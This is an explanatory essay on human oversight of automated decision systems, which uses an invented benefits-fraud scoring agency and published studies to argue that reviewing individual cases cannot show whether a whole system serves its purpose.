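# Human oversight above automated decision systems: setting objectives, reviewing them and judging the whole system

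## Decision pipelines and the levels of oversight above them

Automated decision systems are computer systems that score, rank, approve or refuse cases with little or no human work on each one. Public agencies use them to pick out benefit claims for investigation, banks to grant loans and block card payments, hospitals to decide which scan a doctor should read first, and online platforms to take down posts. Some follow fixed rules that an official wrote, while others use machine-learning models, which find statistical patterns in past cases and apply them to new ones. Both kinds handle far more cases than staff could check by hand.

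People oversee automated decision systems in two ways. In case review, a person checks, approves or overrides one decision at a time. In system-level oversight, people judge the results in aggregate and have the power to change what the system aims at, how it works or whether it runs. A bank that asks a clerk to confirm each refused loan has case review, but it has system-level oversight only if someone also adds up the refusals and asks whether the lending rule is a good one.

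### One claim's path through a pipeline

A decision pipeline is the chain from input data, through a model's score, to an action that affects someone. It includes the staff who take part. As an invented example, a benefits agency scores 200,000 claims a year. One of its claimants is a part-time care worker whose wages vary from month to month.

The chain starts with data: her claim form, her payment history and the wage records her employer files with the tax office. A model turns these into a score that estimates how likely it is that her claim contains an overpayment. Claims that score above a threshold go to an investigator, and the agency has set the threshold so that 10,000 claims a year exceed it. Hers does, so the agency takes action: an investigator opens her file and asks for payslips. The outcome is what happens to her after that. She may repay money the agency never owed her. Or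 her employer may have filed two months' wages as one, and she may spend five weeks proving it while the rent falls due, a hardship the model did not predict.

Darapaneni, Padmaja and Chaithra (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe much the same chain but add feedback at the end, because the effects of a decision become new data. For example, the investigator's finding about the care worker joins the records the agency will use to train its next model. Darapaneni and colleagues also distinguish prediction, recommendation, decision and execution. Here, the score is a prediction, the flag is a recommendation to investigate, the investigator's ruling is a decision, and reclaiming the money is its execution. A fault can occur at any of these stages, and each stage requires a different repair.

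Putting a person at one link leaves the other links automated. The agency's investigators, for example, never chose which claims to look at. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), the data protection authority for the EU's own institutions, warns deployers, the organisations that use a system rather than build it, about this in *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025). Even when a human takes the final decision, the EDPS says, the output they see already contains the software's choices about which data count and what to infer from them.

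Of the 200,000 claims, 10,000 contain an overpayment. The model flags 10,000 claims, and 5,400 of those flags are right. Staff check every flagged claim and no others.

| | Overpayment | No overpayment | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged, and checked by staff | 5,400 | 4,600 | 10,000 |
| Not flagged, and never checked | 4,600 | 185,400 | 190,000 |
| Total | 10,000 | 190,000 | 200,000 |

So 54% of the flags are right, and the flags catch 54% of the overpayments. The two percentages are equal only because the number of flags happens to equal the number of overpayments. Unlike a reader of the table, the agency has no way of knowing the figures in the second row.

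The agency's purpose, the outcome it is legally meant to achieve, is to pay people what they are entitled to. Its objective, the measurable target to which it tunes the pipeline, is the narrower one of producing flags that turn out to be right. Nobody knows the truth about every past claim, so the model learns from a proxy, a measurable quantity that stands in for something harder to measure. Here the proxy is the set of overpayments that earlier investigators recorded.

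### In the loop, on the loop, over the loop, in command

Most writing about oversight describes people by their position relative to a "loop", a term from control engineering. *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) describes early work on remotely operated machines, in which a sensor feeds a controller, the controller drives a motor, and a human operator can join the circuit to watch or reprogram it. Signals in these machines travel in a loop, but a benefits decision draws on data from many places and is not routinely sent back to them. The paper also notes that in everyday speech, keeping someone in the loop means only giving them information, without expecting them to act on it, whereas a control loop exists to change what happens next. Vendors can exploit the confusion between these meanings, a practice the paper calls "humanwashing", by analogy with greenwashing.

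They would rather drop the metaphor for deployed decision systems. It is probably too late for that, since regulators have adopted the terms and guidelines use them. But the terms become usable when we also ask the questions meant to replace them: what can this person see, when can they step in, and does stepping in have any effect?

| Term | What the person sees | What the person can change | In the benefits agency |
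|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | One case, before anything happens | That decision, which cannot go ahead without them | An investigator who must confirm an overpayment before the agency reclaims it |
| On the loop | The running system, through a dashboard, alerts or logs | A decision about to take effect, or the settings for later ones | A supervisor who can halt the flags when their number jumps |
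| Over the loop | In older usage, the same as on the loop; in newer usage, reports on the whole system | Policies, limits on use, whether the system goes on running | A committee that reviews the model every year |
| In command | The system's aggregate results | Whether, when and how to use the system at all | The agency head who can withdraw the model |

The sharpest distinction is between the top two rows. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, define a human in the loop as someone without whose contribution the process yields no decision. With a human on the loop, the process produces decisions by default, and the person can stop or alter them. An older ten-step scale of automation treats this difference as just one more step, from a computer that acts if the human approves to one that acts unless the human vetoes within a set time. Baum and Laux think the human's role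 changes in kind at that step, and they seem right. If the person falls asleep, a process that needs their contribution produces no decisions, while one they only supervise stays running or stopped, as they left it.

A person on the loop can watch the system live, read last week's logs and adjust the system for next week, or set limits before it runs and revise them based on what it does. Baum and Laux call oversight live when the person can act before a decision takes effect, regardless of how much time passes. An official who reviews a batch overnight before the agency releases it is therefore still providing live oversight.

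Their definitions also depend on which process is meant. A car may need its driver's consent to change lanes, choose its own route unless the driver objects, and brake in an emergency faster than any driver could react. Similarly, the benefits agency can truthfully say that a human is in the loop for every overpayment it reclaims, even though no human is in the loop for the 95% of claims that the model doesn't flag.

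"Over the loop" has no settled meaning. Singapore's Personal Data Protection Commission (PDPC) treats it as a synonym for "on the loop". Its example, in the *Model Artificial Intelligence Governance Framework* (2020), is a driver who changes a satnav's settings during the trip. Shepherdson (2026), in *‘Human-in-the-Loop’ Is Not a Magic Wand*, instead uses the term for committees, auditors and senior leaders who decide whether to expand, restrict, pause or retire a system. Shepherdson runs a training company, and the article is evidence of how practitioners now use the term, not of which kinds of oversight work. Anyone who finds the term in a contract should ask which meaning is intended.

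The term "in command" is older and has a more stable meaning. The European Commission's 2019 *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* list it beside "in the loop" and "on the loop". A legal commentary, In Principle's *Human oversight of AI systems*, illustrates it with software that sets employees' pay rises. The person in command checks that the rises taken together keep to a defined level of parity, without examining individual rises.

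System-level oversight can apply whether or not humans review individual cases, so the table does not simply run from more human involvement to less. In one of PDPC's examples, an online shop recommends food products. Because a bad recommendation does little harm, no human intervenes in any of them, but the shop regularly reviews whether that arrangement is still right. Where humans do review cases, that review can never be enough on its own because, as PDPC points out, some risks appear only at group level. If enough investors follow the same stock-picking algorithm, they buy and sell together and the market becomes more volatile, even though a reviewer who checked each recommendation could find nothing wrong with any of them.

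### The task layer and the oversight layer

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed current account of who should do what in human oversight. Its framework grew out of a 2025 seminar of computer scientists, psychologists, lawyers and philosophers. It defines human oversight as deliberate activity with the goal of sufficiently mitigating the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. Because oversight has to be deliberate, having people nearby is not enough, and someone has to assign it, train people for it and give it a place in the organisation.

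Gaube and colleagues' framework has two layers. The task layer includes the job, the AI system, any people who do the job with it, and the rules and routines around them. The oversight layer has its own task, staff, tools and routines, and its staff monitor the task layer and intervene in it. The framework divides oversight into at least three levels. Real-time oversight corrects or stops single outputs before they do harm. Systemic oversight reviews many cases together and changes the model, the task, staff training or the organisation. Compliance oversight enforces legal and contractual duties. At every level, people repeat the same cycle of monitoring, assessing the risk, deciding and intervening.

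In the paper's radiology example, a hospital uses software that looks for bleeding in CT scans of the head, marks suspicious regions and moves urgent scans up the queue.

| | Real-time | Systemic | Compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who | The radiologist reporting the scan | Senior radiologists, safety and quality teams, system designers | Compliance officers, regulators, accreditation bodies |
| Monitor | Flags, heatmaps and confidence scores, beside the image and the patient's history | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, weekly or monthly and after updates | Audit findings, adverse-event notices, reports from the other levels |
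| Assess risk | Could this output harm this patient? | Does the error recur, how widely, and from what cause? | Does it breach the approved use or the allowable risk? |
| Decide | By professional judgement, with set rules for critical findings | Through a safety board or committee, on documented evidence | By formal regulatory procedure |
| Intervene | Override the output, get a second opinion, alert the stroke team | Retrain, redesign, restrict or suspend the software | Order retraining, restrict or withdraw approval |

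Suppose the software misses a bleed on a scan of a patient who recently had brain surgery. Gaube and colleagues expect such tools to do badly on these scans. The radiologist sees the blood and writes the correct report, which protects that patient but doesn't change the software. It will miss the next such bleed too, perhaps when a more tired radiologist is reading the scan. To prevent this, the radiologist has to report the miss, or a safety officer has to spot a run of similar ones. Then the hospital's radiology governance committee can limit the software to patients on whom it works, and the clinical lead can suspend it for the rest and tell the vendor. Escalation means passing a problem from the level where it was noticed to a level that can fix its cause. The levels are roles, not ranks, so one radiologist may use the software, override it and report the pattern in the same shift.

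Another of their examples, from hiring, shows a fault that is hard to see at the lower levels of oversight. Software transcribes recorded job interviews and scores the applicants. Poor audio makes the transcripts less accurate, and they are worse still when English is not the applicant's first language, which can lower those applicants' scores. A hiring manager who notices a garbled transcript can ignore the score and judge that applicant independently. But a technician has to compare scores across groups to see that the software is marking down a whole class of people.

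EDPS instead regards real-time oversight as the most consequential stage, because a person can still act before the output takes effect. This is a strong argument for irreversible decisions, provided the case reaches a person with the time and standing to disagree. In practice, reviewers often lack these. Real-time oversight also does little about the 4,600 overpayments in the benefits agency's unflagged claims, because nobody sees those claims in real time.

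Gaube and colleagues applied the framework to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found a risk that two formally designated overseers would each leave the work to the other, which shows that the framework can reveal a design flaw on paper. They did not test whether organisations arranged this way do less harm. Their definition is also narrower than system-level oversight, because they measure effectiveness by how much harm is reduced. A benefits pipeline that hurt nobody and recovered nothing would do well on that measure, even though the agency would have good reason to scrap it.

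### Bainbridge's meta level

The idea that people should judge an automatic system from above rather than step by step is more than forty years old. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants and flight decks, where designers had automated whatever they could and left an operator to watch the rest. Bainbridge argued that if engineers can fully specify a decision, a computer will make it faster than a person, weighing more factors by more exact criteria. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can only be expected to monitor the decisions "at some meta-level, to decide whether the computer's decisions are 'acceptable'".

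People who quote that line in favour of high-level oversight tend to leave out Bainbridge's conclusion that the monitor "has been given an impossible task". Bainbridge asked how a person can judge whether the computer's decisions are acceptable if the plant uses a computer because human judgement is inadequate to the problem.

System-level oversight can avoid the problem Bainbridge described when results are available. Bainbridge's operator had to judge decisions as they came, and could check them only against their own judgement, which the designers already considered weaker than the system's. Someone reviewing a benefits pipeline at the end of the year can count how many flagged claims contained an overpayment, and needs no skill at predicting overpayments to do so. Where results are missing, as they are for the 190,000 claims that nobody opened, the reviewer faces the same difficulty as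 the operator. Bainbridge also remarked that designers who want to remove the unreliable operator forget that their own errors can be a major source of trouble. An operator reviewing individual decisions is badly placed to find those errors. Finding them takes people who can examine the design itself and have enough expertise and independence to get it changed.

### Correcting errors and revising goals

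The cycle of monitoring, assessing, deciding and intervening needs something to measure against, and in Gaube and colleagues' account that is the set of goals the overseers already have. Where those goals come from, and who notices when they are wrong, is a separate matter. The organisational theorists Chris Argyris and Donald Schön gave it its standard vocabulary in the 1970s. Single-loop learning corrects errors while leaving the goal alone. Their stock illustration is a thermostat, which turns the heating on when the room is colder than its setting and off when it is warmer. Double-loop learning revises the goal, as when someone asks whether the setting is right or whether the room needs heating. (These loops have nothing to do with a human being "in" one. A person can be in the loop on every decision and never get beyond single-loop learning.)

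Baum and Laux draw a similar contrast for AI systems. People who review decisions live or afterwards ask "was this decision acceptable?", while people who set limits in advance ask whether "the space of permissible decisions" has the right bounds. The match with Argyris and Schön is loose, since one can set limits in advance without ever questioning the goal they serve. PDPC describes a small commercial case that fits more closely. Suade Labs, which sells software that helps financial firms with regulatory reporting, had tuned its model to produce false alarms rather than miss items. When it asked its users, some wanted the reverse. Better data would not have fixed this, because the company had assumed a preference that some customers did not share. It then let users adjust the balance.

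Most daily work in the benefits agency is single-loop. If the share of flags that are correct drops from 54% to 48%, analysts look for a change in the wage data, retrain the model or move the threshold. In doing so, they assume that a good flag is one that finds an overpayment.

Suppose that some of the 4,600 flags that found no overpayment led investigators to people whom the agency had been paying too little. Under the objective, each of those flags is an error, and the model should be retrained until it stops raising them, even though they are among the most useful flags it produced for the purpose. An investigator can correct only the claim under review. Analysts who succeed in raising the share of right flags will make such claims harder to find. Only someone with the authority to change what the agency counts as a right flag can resolve the conflict, and they will do so only if they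 hear about the underpaid claimants.

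## Why checking individual decisions does not show whether the system works

One criticism of case review is that reviewers often accept wrong outputs, override right ones or have no time to look. Training, more time and better screens might solve these problems. Another criticism, which those changes would not address, is that even a reviewer who never made a mistake would not know whether the pipeline serves its purpose, because no single file contains that information.

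### How well people review a machine's advice

Lawmakers have mostly assumed that reviewers can do the job. Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that call for people to oversee government software. Green uses "oversight" to mean human judgement at the moment the software produces a particular prediction, which is case review. Twenty of the documents restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation does. Fourteen require that officials keep the discretion to depart from the software. Seven require "meaningful" human involvement, which roughly means a reviewer who can disagree with the software, understands it and weighs other information too. The collection shows which approaches exist, but the counts do not measure how common each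 one is, because ten of the 41 documents concern American risk scores in criminal justice and child welfare, and all ten are about discretion.

Green finds two flaws in these policies. The first is that most people can't do what the policies ask of them. A clerk who clicks "confirm" on every case technically complies with a ban on solely automated decisions. Officials with real discretion don't reliably do better. Police in London who checked matches from live facial recognition believed them about three times as often as they should have. Judges in several American jurisdictions err in the other direction by frequently overriding recommendations to release defendants, which increases detention. They are also often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Explanations don't seem to help much either. In some experiments, explaining a recommendation made people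 trust it more even when it was wrong. Training reduces automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without looking for evidence against it, but doesn't remove it.

Wrong software suggestions can mislead even specialists. EDPS describes a 2023 study in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from software. Their accuracy fell significantly when the suggestion was wrong, regardless of how experienced they were.

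The other flaw Green identifies is political. Promising human review makes doubtful software look safe to adopt, and when the software fails, the reviewer gets blamed. After Detroit police arrested a Black man on a false facial-recognition match, the police chief blamed "sloppy" investigative work and noted that the department had disciplined the detective and the commanding officer. The detective hadn't chosen to buy the software, which by the chief's own account was wrong 96% of the time.

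Courts can make the same mistake. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court considered whether judges may consult COMPAS, a commercial score of the risk that a defendant will be arrested again. The court allowed this as long as judges used their own discretion, and it upheld Loomis's sentence because the trial judge would have imposed the same one without the score. Green's objection is hard to answer. The score can improve sentences only by changing some of them, so there is no reason to consult it if it must not change any.

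Green's verdict on reviewers is too sweeping in one respect. Many of the experiments grade people on how well they predict what the software predicts, such as rearrest, but a judge may depart from a score for reasons it leaves out. This does not justify harsher treatment of Black defendants with the same score. Green also cites an evaluation of a child-welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. But an agency can't assume that its own reviewers are as good. Green would require it to produce evidence that they are, and to win public approval, before it uses the software.

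### An experiment with 1,411 professionals

The Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's in-house science service, tested reviewers of hiring and lending decisions. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2024) first recruited 528 members of the public in Italy and Germany to play the applicants. The applicants spent five minutes adding up sets of four numbers, as a stand-in for work, and played a game in which they received a loan worth €4.30, saw it triple, and chose how much to pay back.

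The researchers used the results to train two versions of a program to predict who would do well at each task. The "generic" version used gender, nationality, age, education, income and an interview score. The "fair" version left out gender and nationality, which lowered accuracy from about 91.5% to 84.5%, though the researchers didn't check either figure on new data.

Then 1,411 human-resources and banking professionals each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs. About a third worked alone, a third saw the fair program's grades, and a third saw the generic program's. The researchers told those who saw grades which program had produced them, and warned those with the generic one that relying on it might lead them to discriminate. They paid each professional according to how well one of the chosen applicants had actually done.

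The professionals were no more likely to follow the fair program than the generic one, and they didn't follow either closely. Even when a program graded one applicant two points above the other, they picked that applicant only about 55% of the time. Most of them would have earned more by just following the program's grades.

Even this weak influence changed who was chosen. The professionals favoured women when they worked alone. They stopped doing so when they used the fair program, and they discriminated against women when they used the generic program, which strongly favoured men. The generic program also biased their choices against Italians, and the fair program did not reduce bias by nationality. The professionals' stated preferences affected their choices just as much with a program as without one.

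Gaudeul and colleagues conclude that they found algorithm aversion, a reluctance to take advice from software even when it is good, and not automation bias. The radiologists relied on their software too much and the recruiters and bankers too little, but both groups failed to take the good advice and reject the bad, a skill that case review depends on.

People often quote the study for another finding, that staff put the company's interests before fairness. It appears without a sample size in the EU Policy Lab's summary, *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025). The finding comes from interviews and workshops with 13 volunteers, not from the experiment. The volunteers saw their role as representing their employer and showed no willingness to challenge its guidelines. Thirteen people are too few to show how common this attitude is, but it is plausible, and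 a reviewer who holds it will pass on whatever bias the organisation already has. The volunteers also complained that they got no feedback on whether decisions had turned out well and too little guidance on when to override.

The experiment has its own limits. It took place online, although EDPS calls it a field experiment. Participants earned about €4 to €6 on average and saw each applicant as six characteristics in a table, whereas a real recruiter has more information and more at stake.

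In Poland, advisers' working conditions limited oversight more than their own judgment did. According to the EDPS, the public employment services used an algorithm between 2014 and 2019 to sort jobseekers into three categories, based on data such as age, education and work history. The category determined how much help a person got. Advisers had the authority to change it, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear rules on when to step in. The system's outputs also gave them little basis for judging whether a category fitted the person. Some local managers discouraged or even forbade overrides because they feared scrutiny from higher authorities. In such an office, even an adviser with excellent judgment might have changed almost no categories.

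In recruiting, however, NERDS, a research group at the IT University of Copenhagen, reports that human recruiters produced lists of candidates that were fairer by gender than the software's own. The fairest lists came from recruiters who looked through the software's suggestions and then searched for more candidates themselves. So reviewers sometimes improve on the software, which Green's work does not rule out.

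The discrimination in the Joint Research Centre's experiment appeared only when the researchers analysed the professionals' almost 17,000 choices together. Each professional saw 12 pairs of applicants and could have given a decent reason for every choice. In a fuller report on the study, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), Gaudeul and colleagues therefore recommend testing for fairness after people have intervened, as well as testing the software beforehand.

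### What a perfect reviewer would miss

Suppose the benefits agency has solved every problem described so far. Its investigators are never tired, biased or wrong, and their managers welcome overrides. The investigators review the 10,000 flagged claims, confirm the 5,400 overpayments and clear the 4,600 honest claimants.

Those honest people come from two groups. They might be two nationalities, or people with steady and irregular wages.

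| | Group A | Group B | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest claimants | 150,000 | 40,000 | 190,000 |
| Wrongly flagged | 3,000 | 1,600 | 4,600 |
| Share of honest claimants wrongly flagged | 2% | 4% | 2.4% |
| Share of all wrong flags | 65% | 35% | 100% |

An honest person in group B is twice as likely to be investigated. Investigators who make no mistakes prevent wrong recoveries, but they can't undo the burden of the investigation itself. The care worker, for example, spent five weeks proving what her employer had done.

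The investigators would not notice either. If 50 of them share the work, each opens 200 files and clears, on average, 60 honest people from group A and 32 from group B. An investigator who kept a tally would conclude, if anything, that the model was harder on group A. If the model had treated the groups alike, the tally would have been about 73 and 19. But the investigator can't tell that 32 is too many without knowing how many honest people each group contains, and almost 98% of honest claimants are never investigated.

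The same investigators also miss all 4,600 overpayments among the unflagged claims, however well they review the flagged ones. To find any of them, the agency would have to review some unflagged claims, ideally picked at random.

### How many people it takes to see the gap

How much data would someone need to detect that group B's rate is double? Statisticians have a standard formula for comparing two proportions:

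$$n = \frac{(z_{1-\alpha/2} + z_{1-\beta})^2 \,[\,p_A(1-p_A) + p_B(1-p_B)\,]}{(p_A - p_B)^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of honest claimants needed from each group, and $p_A$ and $p_B$ are the rates of wrong flags, 0.02 and 0.04. The two $z$ values come from the normal distribution and depend on how sure the analyst wants to be. A significance level $\alpha$ of 5% means that, if the groups really had equal rates, the test would report a gap only one time in twenty. That gives 1.96. Power of 80%, written $1-\beta$, means the test would catch a gap of this size four times in five. That gives 0.84. So:

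$$n \approx \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2 \times (0.0196 + 0.0384)}{0.02^2} \approx 1{,}140$$

In a typical sample of 1,140 honest people from each group, the model would have wrongly flagged about 23 from group A and 46 from group B. The comparison between the groups depends just as much on the other 2,200 or so people, whom the model would not have flagged and a case reviewer never sees.

Detecting a smaller gap requires more people, and telling 2% from 3% takes about 3,820 in each group. The agency has enough claims in a full year that the gap between 2% and 4% is about 19 times its standard error, too large to attribute to chance. An analyst with the right table would find this gap in an afternoon, while 50 investigators checking individual claims would miss it all year even if they made no mistakes.

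The agency doesn't know which unflagged claimants are honest. If it treats them all as honest, the overall error will be small, because only 4,600 of the 190,000 aren't, but it could matter if most of those 4,600 are in one group. A gap between the groups also doesn't prove that the model is unfair. Group B may have more irregular wages, and these may be linked to overpayments. Someone would then have to decide whether that justifies investigating honest people in group B twice as often, and reviewing individual files can't settle that.

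### Errors that arrive together

The formula also assumes that errors are independent from one person to the next, which is often false with software. A model repeats the same mistake on every file that has the feature it misreads, while fifty investigators working without a model would make different mistakes.

If each of 10,000 decisions has a 1% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, there will be about 100 errors, give or take 10 or so. If the errors all depend on one shared fault, there is a 99% chance of no errors and a 1% chance that all 10,000 decisions are wrong. The average is 100 errors in both cases, and any single decision has the same 1% chance of being wrong. Reviewing one decision therefore does not show whether the agency faces about 100 errors, which would be a nuisance, or a small chance of 10,000, which would be a catastrophe.

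Most real faults fall in between. Say a popular payroll program sometimes files two months' wages as one, as the care worker's employer did, and the model flags 900 people in a year because of it. Divided among 50 investigators, that is 18 cases each. Each investigator correctly clears all 18 and attributes them to employers' mistakes. Only somebody who sorts the wrong flags by payroll program will see that all 900 have the same cause.

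Clustering also makes gaps between groups harder to establish. If the sample contains 20 claimants per employer and errors within an employer have a correlation of just 0.05, the analyst needs 1 + 19 × 0.05 = 1.95 times as many people, or about 2,220 instead of 1,140.

### Correct decisions under a bad rule

So far some of the pipeline's outputs have been wrong. But the rule itself can be the problem, even when every decision follows it exactly.

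The rule behind a decision may itself be unlawful, as was the method of calculating debts in Robodebt, the Australian debt-recovery scheme that ran from 2016 to 2019. A reviewer who checks whether staff have applied such a method properly will approve unlawful decisions, and more careful checking will make the agency apply the unlawful method more consistently.

The rule may also cost more than it recovers. Suppose each investigation costs the benefits agency €500 and the average overpayment it finds is €800. The 5,400 recoveries bring in €4.32 million and the 10,000 investigations cost €5 million, so the scheme loses €680,000 a year even though every recovery is correct. The agency might still want the scheme as a deterrent, but somebody has to decide that, and nothing in the files would prompt an investigator to raise the question.

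Similarly, in Poland, an adviser with time, training and a supportive manager could have moved a jobseeker from one of the three categories to another, but could not have decided whether three categories were a sensible way to ration help.

### Douek and Klonick on platforms

Legal scholars have debated much the same issue in content moderation, where online platforms decide which posts to take down. Douek (2022), in *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, argues that lawmakers picture moderation as a kind of court system, in which the platform writes rules, moderators apply them to one post at a time, and unhappy users appeal. Lawmakers who see it this way try to make platforms accountable by giving users more notice, more reasons and more appeals. Douek thinks this produces "accountability theatre". She sees moderation as mass administration and argues that regulators should look at the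 choices a platform makes before anyone posts anything.

In an interview with the editor of Tech Policy Press, published as *A Conversation with evelyn douek* (Hendrix, 2022), Douek explained the reasons, starting with scale. Douek guessed that Facebook had made about 300,000 decisions to remove posts since the conversation began. No platform can get all of those right, so it has to choose which mistakes it would rather make. Early in the pandemic, Facebook banned advertisements for masks and ended up removing posts by volunteers who sewed them. A looser filter would have kept the volunteers' posts but let through more sellers of fake masks. An appeal can restore one volunteer's post, but it doesn't show how strict the filter should be.

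Some harms aren't visible in any single post. Much of what Russian influence operations published around the 2016 American election was innocuous; Douek's example is a Bernie Sanders colouring book. It was objectionable because a coordinated network of accounts promoted it under false identities. A moderator who saw only one post would have no reason to remove it.

Appeals also give a skewed picture of the errors. Facebook's Oversight Board, the independent body that Meta set up in 2020 to hear appeals, reported in one quarter that 20 times as many people appealed to restore their own posts as to remove someone else's. Douek sees no reason to believe that Facebook is 20 times worse at removing posts than at leaving them up. People appeal more over their own posts because they care more about them. The problem is more extreme at the benefits agency, because no one appeals against not having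 been investigated.

Klonick (2023), in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men*, agrees that moderation is a system and that individual decisions are a poor way to send signals back to it. Much of the reply is about who deserves credit. Klonick says that Douek built the "standard picture" from eight works, and that scholars, including Klonick, had described moderation as a complex system for years. Three of Klonick's other objections matter to people outside this dispute.

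The first concerns logic. If moderation is a system, individual decisions are parts of it, and you can't understand a forest by ignoring the trees. Klonick also worries that setting up a choice between the two approaches will put hard-won protections for users at risk, when systemic reforms could sit alongside them. Finally, Klonick doubts that Douek's remedies would escape the theatre. They include annual plans, compliance reports and audits, with a government agency to enforce them, and Klonick points to research on factories by Ethan Bernstein, who found that workers under closer observation can become better at hiding what they do. (Klonick also thinks a government agency that oversees speech is dangerous in itself, an objection with less force for benefits or loans.)

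Klonick is right that the two approaches are compatible, and Douek doesn't quite deny it, accepting that an individual error can be "the canary in the coal mine". They disagree about how to divide resources between the two. Douek's case for devoting less to individuals is strongest for social media. One draft of the EU's Digital Services Act would have kept appeals open for six months, and by then, as Douek says, the world has usually moved on from a Facebook post. Correcting an individual error matters more to a benefits claimant whose rent is due. But Douek's point about evidence applies equally to the benefits agency, which will not learn from appeals how often it is wrong, however many it hears and however fairly it decides them.

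### What case review is good for

Checking individual decisions most clearly benefits the people whose cases are checked. The care worker keeps her money when an investigator looks at her payslips and sees that her employer filed two months' pay as one. Reforming the model next spring would not help her pay this month's rent. Green criticises oversight policies but accepts that doing justice to individuals requires human judgement when a decision depends on ethics or context.

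Reviewers can also take account of facts that the designers never thought to include. HIIG, a Berlin institute for research on the internet and society, gives examples from lending. An applicant's income may have dropped because she is on parental benefits, or she may own property that could secure the loan. A scoring rule that leaves these facts out will refuse her, but an analyst who asks about them can correct the decision. It helps if the organisation has told analysts that their job is to look for such facts. Asking them to second-guess the model's arithmetic is a much worse use of their time, because people did badly at that in the experiments.

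Checking individual decisions can also give early warning of a wider problem. The Oversight Board took up an appeal over a post that Facebook had removed even though it was nearly identical to one by the broadcaster Al Jazeera, and decided that the post should have stayed up. As the Dangerous Speech Project recounts in *Content Moderation Needs Auditing at Scale Starting with Israel and Palestine*, the Board also recommended that Meta commission an independent examination of whether its moderation in Arabic and Hebrew, including the automated part, was free of bias. Campaigners had wanted a broader public audit. The appeal couldn't show whether moderation in the two languages was biased, but without it the Board might not have recommended the examination.

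### When the average is good and the person is wronged

Even if case review can't show whether the system works, the agency should not watch only its totals, because totals can improve while some people's treatment gets worse.

Suppose the agency retrains its model. Wrong flags fall from 3,000 to 2,000 in group A but rise from 1,600 to 2,000 in group B. The overall rate of wrong flags drops from 2.4% to 2.1%, and the agency reports progress. But an honest person in group B now has a 5% chance of being investigated, up from 4%. Splitting the figures by group would reveal this if someone had thought of the right groups.

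Even a table split by every conceivable group may not show how the errors fall on particular people. Suppose the same 190,000 honest people claim for five years, and the model wrongly flags the original 2.4% of them each year. If the wrong flags were random, about 26 people would face three or more investigations in that time. But the model doesn't pick at random. If it flags people for irregular wages, and the same people have irregular wages every year, the same 4,600 people could be investigated five years running. The annual figure would be 2.4% in both cases. To tell them apart, the agency has to follow claimants from year to year, or take notice when the care worker writes that this is her fifth investigation and the first four found nothing.

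## Who sets the objective, and how a purpose becomes a number

Before a model scores anyone, people choose what it should predict, how many claims it should flag and what an investigator may do about a flag. If the same model flags the care worker five years in a row, the reasons go back to those choices. Usually different people make them, months or years apart, and nobody approves the combined result.

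### From a law to a flag

The legislature sets a public agency's purpose and the board sets a company's, usually in general terms. A benefits law, for example, defines who is entitled to what and requires the agency to pay it. A minister may then add a more specific target, such as cutting overpayments by a fifth. Finding an underpaid claimant still serves the law but does not help the agency meet that target.

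Laws can also combine aims that nobody has ranked. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) describes research on American housing vouchers, whose priority categories reflected a loose mix of health needs, ties to the local community and ideas about who deserves help. Caseworkers can make do with such a mix, but nobody can train a model until someone has picked one quantity to predict or set weights for several.

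A data scientist or a product owner, the manager who decides what a software team builds, typically picks that quantity, the target variable. They choose from what the database holds. The benefits agency has a field for overpayments found and none for hardship caused, so it predicts overpayments. Someone must still choose between predicting whether there is an overpayment and predicting its amount, and that choice is easy to overlook. A claim with a 90% chance of a €50 overpayment has an expected overpayment of €45, while a claim with a 20% chance of a €5,000 overpayment has an expected overpayment of €1,000. A model that predicts whether there is an overpayment puts the €50 claim first, and a model that predicts the amount puts the €5,000 claim first. A minister would probably have a view on which claimant to investigate, but ministers rarely hear about the choice.

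Sometimes a vendor has already chosen the objective. Liu and colleagues note that many public bodies lack the data or staff to build a model, and buy one that its developer built for another population or task. *Bridging Predictions and Interventions* (Raji, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a later article by much the same group, gives the example of the VI-SPDAT, which scores homeless people's vulnerability. The US federal government required local services to adopt some formal way of setting priorities, and many adopted this tool, although nobody had initially funded wide validation of it. Its designers thus had a large say in who got housing in those places.

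An operations manager often sets the threshold by counting staff. The benefits agency can open 10,000 files a year, so it flags the 10,000 highest scores. It could instead ask when an investigation is worth making. Let $p$ be the probability that a claim contains an overpayment, $B$ the money recovered if it does, $C$ the cost of investigating, and $H$ the harm to an honest person, expressed in euros. An investigation is worthwhile when

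$$pB > C + (1-p)H, \quad \text{that is, when} \quad p > \frac{C+H}{B+H}$$

With the earlier figures of €800 recovered and €500 spent, the threshold is 62.5% if harm is given no weight. It rises to about 73% if five weeks of proving one's innocence counts as a harm of €300. But only 54% of the agency's flags are right, and the share is presumably lower among the claims that only just qualified. The agency flags as many claims as its staff can open, as if investigations had some further benefit, perhaps deterrence, that made up the difference, but nobody has decided that they do.

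Somebody should also set limits on errors, because without a written limit any gap between the groups is acceptable by default. The agency could require that the system wrongly flag honest people in one group at no more than 1.25 times the rate in any other group, which would rule out the rates of 4% in group B and 2% in group A. Discrimination law gives lawyers a say, but it seldom sets a number, so data scientists tend to pick a fairness measure themselves or report only overall accuracy.

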